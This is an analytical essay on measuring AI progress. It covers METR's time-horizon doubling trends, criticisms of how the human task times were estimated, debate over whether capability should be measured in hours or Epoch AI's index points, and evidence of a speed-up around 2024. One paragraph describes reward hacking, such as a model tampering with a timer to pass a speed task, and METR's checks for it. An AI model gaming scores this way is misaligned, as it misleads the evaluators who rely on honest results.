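GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds in 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested when the study came out in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, which is nearly 11 doublings in six years. Using all the frontier models in between, Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

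The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The reasoning model o1 did so in two of 32. o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, but its failures were on harder tasks because it had succeeded on more of the easy ones.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed some tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. It then retested 14 models, including these:

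| Model | Released | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon in version 1.1 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) |

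The older models' horizons mostly got shorter and the newer ones' got longer, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (about 4.3 months). METR compared mostly the same models both times, so the change came mainly from the new tasks, which METR thinks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because it reused the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

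The range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over 12. METR calculates such ranges by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. A sample that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The note's author, one of the method's main developers, had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

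### When the tasks ran out

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

The range was so wide because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate the length at which it fails half the time, and few such tasks were left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that the set had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that estimates of horizons above 16 hours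 were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models were weaker at work that required judgment.

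The best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information for both figures. They fit the earlier results fairly well. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, and doubling every 3.6 months would turn Opus 4.6's 12 hours into about 46 in that time, close to the 40 hours in a working week. This is only a rough check, because the two models' estimates come from different sets of tasks and the one for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

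A doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the original seven months. The change could reflect faster progress by the models, different tasks or both. The four-month doubling time that both news articles attribute to the original chart is from the later trend.

Forecasts have changed quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the best model's horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Astra reached about 40 hours in September. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had extended their trend and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, it would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027.

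### Problems with the human times

METR uses only successful attempts to estimate a task's length. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so METR ignored the times from nearly half of the attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after six. METR would set the task's length at three hours, although the third person's attempt suggests it can take more than six. METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but accepts that counting failures would increase its estimates.

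*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) did count them, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. The check also covered other sources of uncertainty, such as tasks with few human attempts or no successful ones. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

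The doubling time is stable because an error that affects all tasks equally also affects all models equally. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, the horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 both double, and the growth rate between them stays the same.

Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the other 26 take. Those tasks hardly affect the horizon of GPT-4, which fails nearly all of them, but they strongly affect the horizons of newer models. Based on the version 1.1 figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 alone, the horizon grew 91-fold in 32 months, doubling about every five months. If the estimates for long tasks were too high and Opus 4.5's real horizon were half as long, the doubling time would be nearly six months.

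METR acknowledges this problem in its note and credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that wrong estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR argues that because the tasks' lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, even a fairly large error at one end wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but it is weaker for the trend since 2024, which covers a much smaller range of task lengths. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

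How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the version 1.1 results for 26 models. They found that tasks get steadily harder for models as they get longer for people, except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. METR's formula can't represent this flat stretch. A more flexible curve better predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fitting. It changed the horizons of models in or near the flat stretch, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

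### Which humans, and which successes?

The people METR timed had never seen the tasks before, whereas most professionals work on projects they know well. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as METR would predict from the contractors' times, but less often than it would predict from the maintainers' times. A repair at the limit of a model's two-hour horizon might therefore take a maintainer seven to 24 minutes.

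METR says we should compare models with a new employee or a freelancer. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to hire a contractor for a self-contained job, but poor for one deciding whether a model could replace a programmer who has worked on the same product for five years.

Some successes may also be undeserved because of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the job. For instance, a model asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review to correct the scores. When it made version 1.1, it also removed or repaired tasks that were easy to cheat on. These checks should catch crude tricks, but nobody can be sure how many subtler ones they miss.

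A related problem is that developers train models on automatically scored tasks much like METR's. METR says in its note that to avoid overestimating what models can do in real work, it would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard.

### Why 50%?

A 50% success rate is a low standard. Few people would use an accounting program that got half of their tax returns wrong, and METR accepts that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 50% rate is more useful when someone can easily check the result, for example by running a program's tests.

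METR chose 50% largely because it's easier to measure. For the model in the worked example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds. To check a number like that, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

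The 80% horizon is a compromise, but results on longer tasks still affect it because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, h and α. Suppose a new model solves more eight-hour tasks than its predecessor and the same number of 30-minute tasks. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. METR says that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it didn't have enough tasks to fit one well.

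METR mainly replies that the choice of percentage hardly affects the growth rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at about the same pace. It expects the same of the 99% horizon, which is a sensible guess, but nobody has measured that horizon.

### Is there such a thing as a year-long task?

Cotra suspects that time horizons may stop being a meaningful measure at several weeks of work, even if longer tasks are added, because long projects usually consist of shorter ones. Debugging a failing test can't be split between people, since each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. A month's work on an online shop might go faster if one person built the checkout and another built the stock list.

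If all long projects divided up neatly, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that strangers could do might itself take two months. But she thinks it could work for a surprising number of software projects, because AI agents are cheap and will write far more documentation than people have patience for. By March 2026, agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer), which would each take one person weeks or months. These projects had unusually precise specifications, however, and the results weren't perfect.

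Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need, instead of how many hours one person would. A project that a hundred people could finish in two days would then be rated much easier than one that would take them three months no matter how they divided the work.

METR's note adds that it isn't clear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model can do what an employee does in three years with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the same work with no feedback at all. None of METR's tasks at the time involved a conversation with a person, so the tasks couldn't distinguish between the two.

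### Horizons outside software

The horizons above apply only to METR's mix of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to other benchmarks, with these results in July 2025:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, school maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
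| Using a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | about as fast |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | not comparable | 0.6 doublings a year |

A model that could do 100-minute programming tasks at that time could therefore do only about one to two and a half minutes of clicking through menus and filling in forms. METR attributes this partly to models' poor visual perception. Both horizons were growing at similar rates, so the ratio between them was staying about the same. If its horizon doubled every four months, computer use would take roughly two years to reach the level that programming had already reached.

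Driving improved much more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate, performance grows by about 50% a year, whereas doubling every four months multiplies it by eight in a year. Even so, METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

In some areas, human time may be the wrong measure. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but METR doubts that this amounts to a one-hour horizon, because a person needs an hour to watch the video even if the question is only what colour the car was. Price doesn't work as a substitute for time either. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between how much a job paid and how often a model could do it. Better-paid jobs presumably take longer, so success should have fallen as pay rose. METR's note says its author still doesn't know why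 it didn't.

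## Is the growth exponential because of the AI or because of the scale?

Epoch AI's index (ECI) and METR's time horizons seem to show very different kinds of progress. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, apart from a bend in 2024, while the time horizons have grown exponentially. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the time horizon in METR's version 1.1 grew to about 61 times its length.

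The two charts are consistent because a straight line on the ECI chart corresponds to an exponential curve on the horizon chart. A 61-fold increase is 5.9 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of about four ECI points. Epoch AI put the figure at roughly five when it launched the index. At five points per doubling, a model series that gains 15 points a year also doubles its horizon three times a year, making it eight times as long.

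The formulas behind the two measures are also nearly the same. The logarithm of the horizon corresponds to the ECI's capability score, and the logarithm of the task's length to difficulty, as Kwa and colleagues note in an appendix. METR could have published the logarithms and shown a nearly straight line, and Epoch AI could publish 2^(ECI/5) and show an exponential. Neither change would alter any test result or any model's rank.

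### Why a growth rate needs equal units

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis concludes that neither chart shows the true shape of AI progress. Claims about growth need an interval or ratio scale, and Lewis argues that we have no such scale for AI capability.

Lewis separates two links, one from the score to the thing it measures, and one from that thing to what we care about. Both are tight in sprinting. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. We can time a footballer just as precisely, but one who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. When a link is loose, the score is good enough for ranking people but not for measuring the gaps between them. If I get six out of ten on a maths test and you get four, I'm probably better at maths than you, but it would be silly to say I'm 50% better.

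### Where the ECI's units come from

Each ECI point represents the same amount of improvement only because Epoch AI assumes an S-shaped curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted the scores just as well (it explained 87% of the variation, against 86% for the S-curve). On the straight line, the first rise is about one and a half times as large as the second.

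Using a different curve for every benchmark at once would probably change the small gaps between models more than the overall trend. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their simple ranks, so even ignoring the size of the gaps gives similar results.

He is more worried by the assumption that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape, whether they test chess or chemistry. If the shape can vary, the results determine only the order of the models. Suppose models were improving more slowly, but each new benchmark separated them more finely than the last. Scores might then rise as fast as before. The ECI can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if the curves otherwise have the same shape. (Lewis uses a related argument to question the 2024 bend.)

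Even well-justified units can measure something other than ability. Elo ratings can be converted into "strengths" that have a true zero, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. Lewis accepts that this is a real ratio scale for winning. But the best chess programs never lose to people, partly because people blunder and the programs don't, and we wouldn't call them infinitely better at chess. Similarly, a model with twice the odds of answering maths questions correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

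### Six percentage points per doubling

Hours seem to avoid these problems because they have equal units and a true zero. But Lewis points out that plotting the percentage of METR's tasks that each model solves gives almost the same trend as plotting the horizon on a logarithmic axis. Each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

A steady rise in a model's score can produce exponential growth in its time horizon because of how the task lengths are spaced. For example, ten tasks might take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each model might solve every task up to some length and none longer. A model that solves five tasks then has a horizon of 16 minutes, one that solves six has a horizon of 32, and one that solves seven has a horizon of 64. If each year's model solves one more task, the score rises by ten percentage points a year and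 the horizon doubles. METR's real tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point but is more suspicious of the trend. It recovers the exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, and concludes that the trend follows almost automatically from METR's S-shaped curve. This conclusion goes too far. A METR employee replied in the comments that many other curves produce the same trend, and another commenter pointed out that solving one more task continues the trend only if it happens at the right time. If models had stopped improving for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing, whatever curve METR used.

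The straight line in the raw scores depends more on METR's choice of tasks than the exponential growth in the horizon does. If the tasks took 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 hours, and the horizon grew from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, the models would solve 1, 2, 4, 8 and then all 16 tasks. The raw score would then grow exponentially instead of in a straight line, but the horizon would still double each time. Lewis accepts that the growth in horizons is an empirical finding, not something METR built into its definition.

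### Does human time rise exponentially with difficulty?

Similar exponential trends appear in several kinds of task, so Lewis looks for a general cause. He suggests that it lies in how long people take:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

A task takes ten times as long for each extra unit of difficulty, and a tenth as long for each extra unit of ability. Lewis can recall an answer from the times tables almost instantly, but thinks he would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a maths PhD qualifying exam.

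Suppose the best models manage tasks of difficulty 1 in one year, 2 in the next and 3 in the year after. If METR timed people with an ability of 1, and the formula gave times in minutes, those tasks would take them 1, 10 and 100 minutes. The models' horizon would grow tenfold each year, although the difficulty they could manage rose by only 1 each time. Timing more skilled people would shorten all the horizons but leave the growth rate the same.

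Research on human response times gives this some support. According to Lewis, response times are roughly lognormal in settings from simple reactions to untimed online tests, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the typical time is 20 minutes, about as many people take more than 40 minutes as take less than 10. Psychologists often model a person's ability as a factor that multiplies these times, so a slower person might take one and a half times as long on everything.

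METR's data look similar. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a lognormal curve fits the differences in how long people take on the same task reasonably well. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length, and this factor did not clearly differ between tasks.

This is good evidence that people's times differ by multiples rather than by fixed numbers of minutes. It's weaker evidence that time rises exponentially with difficulty, because the statistical models' difficulty estimates are based partly on those times. To test Lewis's formula properly, researchers would need a measure of difficulty that has equal units and isn't based on time, which they don't have. Lewis says whether to accept his reading is partly a matter of taste.

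### One update against all earlier progress

Lewis's best argument against treating hours as units of ability uses two versions of Claude. He puts the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes, while GPT-2's was two seconds.

| Step | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

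If we measured ability in minutes, this update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it is only a tenth as large as the progress since GPT-2 when measured in doublings.

Lewis admits that the exact comparison is shaky. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and on the 80% horizon the update is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. METR found that the model's 50% horizon falls from 719 minutes (about 12 hours) to 431 (about seven hours) without the few tasks that are public. Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved also lowers it, to about nine hours, even though this can only improve the model's results, because it changes the shape of the fitted curve.

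But more accurate measurements wouldn't remove the oddity, because anything that doubles every six months grows as much in the last six months as in all the time before. By Lewis's calculation, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large in minutes as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimated that the later step was possibly twice as large on their scale, and noted that many people had been less impressed by it.

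The claim that one update added more hours than decades of research did makes sense if the hours measure the longest job a company can delegate to a model. A company that could hand over five-hour jobs and can now hand over 12-hour jobs has gained seven hours, which is more than the five it had before. It's hard to believe, though, that the update improved the model's ability more than those decades of research did.

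A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *General capability* objected that we should take the logarithm of the horizon. Lewis replied that a logarithmic axis may make a better chart, but that we would still have to decide whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

### A pupil on the same scale

We can apply the same reasoning to a child. Suppose we measure a pupil as METR measures models, by how long the problems she can solve take maths graduates. At eight, she can do 7 × 8, which takes the graduates two seconds. At 26, she finishes a doctorate by solving a problem that would take them 1,000 hours. Her horizon has grown by a factor of 1.8 million. That is nearly 21 doublings in 18 years, or one about every ten months.

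These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a huge increase. So if a growing time horizon shows that AI improves exponentially, it shows that people do too. The slogan's contrast between exponential AI and slow human learners comes partly from measuring AI in hours and people in school years.

If we accept that the pupil has become a million times better at maths, Lewis points out, large multiples become less impressive when we apply them to AI. A model could be 100 or 1,000 times better than an average expert and still be far from the best human work. He asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If we would rather say the pupil made steady progress, we should be willing to describe the models the same way.

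### The case for an exponential in hours

When METR compared the exponential with other curves, Kwa and colleagues found that it explained at least 96% of the variation in horizons, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. METR also rejects an S-curve because it sees no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the prediction of where it levels off.

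*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) fitted an S-curve and placed recent progress on its nearly straight middle part. Later models don't fit that pattern. The best time horizon rose by about five hours between 2019 and November 2025, then by about 35 hours in the next ten months.

The choice of scale even affects which curve fits best. The February paper measured its errors in hours. If a curve predicts six hours for a model that reaches 12, it's wrong by six hours, but if it predicts two minutes for a model that reaches four, it's wrong by only two minutes. The newest models therefore almost completely determine the fit. On a logarithmic scale, both errors are one doubling and count equally.

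*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* fitted a hyperbola to the hours but an exponential to their logarithms. When a commenter fitted both curves to the hours, the exponential had the smaller error (0.107 against 0.141).

These comparisons support the claim, which Lewis doesn't dispute, that horizons measured in hours have grown roughly exponentially. They can't show whether hours are proportional to capability, because every curve compared uses hours as its scale.

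The best reason to measure in hours is that they mean something outside the test. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) distrusts the shape of most benchmark charts, since a designer can stretch part of the scale by adding more tasks of similar difficulty, but makes an exception for time horizons because they estimate a real quantity. Employers also pay for work by the hour. Lewis agrees that "can do tasks twice as long" is a reasonable first attempt at "twice as productive", but doubts that a model's value rises in exact proportion to its horizon.

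Lewis also considers that our intuitions may be wrong. We hear sounds on a roughly logarithmic scale, so a sound with ten times the energy doesn't seem ten times as loud. Perhaps the pupil's ability really does grow a millionfold and we perceive it as steady progress. He can't rule this out, but METR promoted the time horizon as an *intuitive* measure, so the fact that its implications seem so strange counts against measuring ability in hours.

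### The case for ECI points

Epoch AI treats equal gains on its index as equally impressive. According to a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model can raise its score only by making progress on several benchmarks that other models find difficult. This is a good reason to prefer the ECI to METR's measure as a summary of general progress, since METR's tasks are mostly about software, but it doesn't show that a ten-point gain is equally impressive everywhere on the scale.

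Lewis concedes that some scales are clearly worse than others. Capability is surely closer to being proportional to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the 250th power. But many sensible scales remain, and progress looks linear on some of them and exponential on others.

### Could AI get its own thermometer?

Temperature once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at both fixed points but disagree in between. At first nobody could say which was right. Lewis, drawing on Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, describes how scientists solved this by repeatedly using theory to improve measurement and measurement to improve theory. Thermodynamics eventually gave them a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

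Lewis sees some hope of doing the same for AI. Models don't get tired, and researchers can reset them, retest them, and remove parts to see what changes. Fairly regular laws also relate the computation used in training to how well a model predicts text. A theory might connect these laws to the tasks that models can do.

The ECI and the time horizon disagree about the basic shape of the curve, whereas early thermometers nearly agreed, because most liquids expand at a fairly steady rate. AI also has no equivalent of freezing and boiling water, which anyone could use to check a thermometer. Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models, but that doesn't show whether the steps between them are equal.

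### What doesn't depend on the scale

Without such a theory, the safest claims are those that stay true however we stretch or squeeze the scale, as long as the models stay in the same order.

| Claim | True on every scale that keeps the order? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes |
| One developer reached a certain level eight months after another | Yes |
| One developer took twice as long as another to get from level A to level B | Yes |
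| The step to GPT-5 was bigger than the step to GPT-4 | No |
| This model is twice as capable as that one | No |
| Capability is growing exponentially | No |
| Progress is accelerating | No |

The third claim holds on any scale because both developers cover the same distance. If one takes eight months to get from the level of o1 to that of GPT-5 and another takes 16, the second is half as fast over that stretch. But if the first developer then takes another eight months to get from GPT-5 to some higher level, we can't say whether it has sped up unless we know how the two distances compare.

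Adding a unit can make the last four claims meaningful. For example, METR's evidence supports the claim that the time horizon, measured in hours of human work, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The claim that AI became twice as capable every seven months also requires assuming that capability is proportional to those hours.

We can sometimes roughly compare gaps without units. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is obviously larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, it's reasonable to say that models improved more between GPT-2 and GPT-5 than between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but not to say how many times more.

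## Has the rate of improvement risen?

The best models have improved faster since 2024 than before on both main scales, and Epoch AI estimates that the rate nearly doubled. There is less agreement about the cause and about whether progress sped up again in late 2025.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the growth rate is the number of points the best score gains each year. For time horizons, it is the number of doublings each year. An upward bend in the ECI line corresponds to a shorter doubling time for horizons.

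### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a bend using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had the highest score so far when they came out, and fitted a line that can change direction once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t*)

Here t is time in years and t* is the date of the bend. The best score rises by b points a year before that date and by b + c afterwards. The researchers tried 5,000 dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

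About five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 8.3 points a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, and at 15.5, about every four. These doubling times are close to METR's own figures. But in METR's original horizons, the researchers found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using standard criteria that penalise extra numbers. One criterion still favoured the bent line by odds of 13.5 to 1, and another by 5.7 to 1. The bent line also did better in 80–90% of 2,000 trials in which the researchers drew new samples from the 17 models. The bend is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 90% range for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

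Some of the early scores are also very uncertain. GPT-3.5's range is 104 to 122, and 18 points is more than two years of progress at the old rate.

The date is odd because the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The method may explain the gap, because the two halves of the fitted line have to meet, so the line can't jump. If the best score did jump in September, the line would fit best by starting to rise more steeply before then.

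A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, allows for a jump by fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and the best of the others gained 6. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was about 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The researchers counted every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. This mislabels a few later models, such as GPT-4.1, but only record-setting models affect the lines, and GPT-4.1 didn't set a record. The slower line stops in February 2025, so we can't tell whether later non-reasoning models would have stayed on it.

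### Eight curves, tested on later models

A curve that fits old scores well may still predict new ones badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later models. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- a mathematics index that combines several benchmarks, from school competition problems to FrontierMath
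- an index made from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|
| Straight line | stays the same |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | changes once, possibly with a jump |
| Line with at most one bend | changes once at most |
| Line with an added logarithmic term | keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
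| Quadratic | rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | keeps rising, at a speed that depends on the power |
| Exponential | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | rises towards infinity at a fixed date |

The second measure is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means the horizon grows exponentially. An exponential curve means the "double exponential" growth that Harris and Raskin predicted in 2023.

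For the ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves only to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the actual scores over the next six months. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated the test until the data ran out. A curve that is too flexible does badly on this test because it fits random variation in the old scores and extends it into its predictions.

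The main conclusions also stayed the same with shorter and longer forecasts and with four ways of preparing the data. One of these ways corrected for developers now releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The comparison slightly favoured this split, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well when they chose it.

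WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted progress on it best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models much for these conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

### One step up or a continuing climb

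A one-time rise in the growth rate has very different consequences from a rate that keeps rising. Take two imaginary indices. The first gains 8 points a year for two years, then 15 a year from then on. The second gains 7 points in the first year, and each year's gain is a third larger than the last. These are their total gains:

| After | One step up | Continuing climb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 7 |
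| 2 years | 16 | 16 |
| 3 years | 31 | 29 |
| 4 years | 46 | 45 |
| 5 years | 61 | 67 |
| 6 years | 76 | 97 |

For the first four years, the two totals differ by at most two points, which is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. After six years they differ by 21 points. When converted to time horizons, the first total grows exponentially throughout, with a shorter doubling time after the second year, while the second grows superexponentially.

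Epoch AI has only about four years of data, so it can't tell which kind of growth this is. To test how secure the best-performing curve was, the researchers repeated the comparison, leaving out one model or a tenth of the period at a time. Any curve that beat it in at least 5% of these trials remained a candidate. On each of the three measures, several curves with a rising growth rate did nearly as well as the separate lines.

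Newer data fit a single step quite well. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is straight from September 2024 to June 2026. Extending it to early December gives a predicted best score of 169, with a 90% range from 165 to 175. The best score is now 173, but that is on the revised index, which scores GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 about two points higher than the September version did. On the September scale it would be roughly 171, a little above the line and well within the range. A slow continuing climb could also produce that score.

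### Easily checked answers

Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics. A computer can check whether a program works or an answer is right, so developers can use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems without paying people to mark the answers. A legal argument or a tactful letter is much harder to score automatically, and progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much.

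Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that in March 2026, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks, given a budget similar to the cost of having a person do the work. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at the time was about 12 hours. Even the bottom of Redwood Research's range is about 14 times as long, assuming a working month of 167 hours.

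WeirdML doesn't settle the matter. Its tasks ask for code that makes accurate predictions, so a computer can easily score them too. If its flat trend is right, progress didn't speed up in some kinds of programming either, perhaps those where a model can't keep testing and correcting its work.

This objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it. Models did start improving faster at programming and mathematics, which matter a great deal to the companies that build them, but we can't assume they also started improving faster at everything else.

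### A change in the tests

The tests may also have changed more than the models did. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, so the ECI has to rate old and new models mostly on different tests. Newer tests contain a lot of multi-step mathematics, programming and puzzles, which reasoning models are good at.

Suppose models have two abilities, knowledge and problem-solving, and that every year knowledge improves by 5 points and problem-solving by 15. Old benchmarks are 80% knowledge and 20% problem-solving, so scores on them rise by 7 points a year (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15). New benchmarks have the opposite mix, so scores on them rise by 13 points a year. An index that switched from the old benchmarks to the new ones would show the yearly gain almost doubling, although neither ability was improving any faster.

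METR's time horizons have a similar weakness, since adding more long tasks in January 2026 shortened the estimated recent doubling time. If reasoning models are especially good at the kind of long task METR chose, both measures could show faster improvement for the same reason.

Non-reasoning models kept gaining only about 6 points a year until early 2025, which is the best evidence that the new benchmarks didn't stretch the scale for every model. If they had, non-reasoning models would have seemed to speed up too. The new benchmarks could still favour reasoning models in particular. The mathematics index provides a little more evidence that the speed-up is real, because it sped up without any change from knowledge questions to mathematics, but its newer problems need longer chains of reasoning than its older ones.

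A cleaner test would give the same questions to models from 2022 to 2026. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models.

I would expect a change in the tests to explain part of the bend but not all of it.

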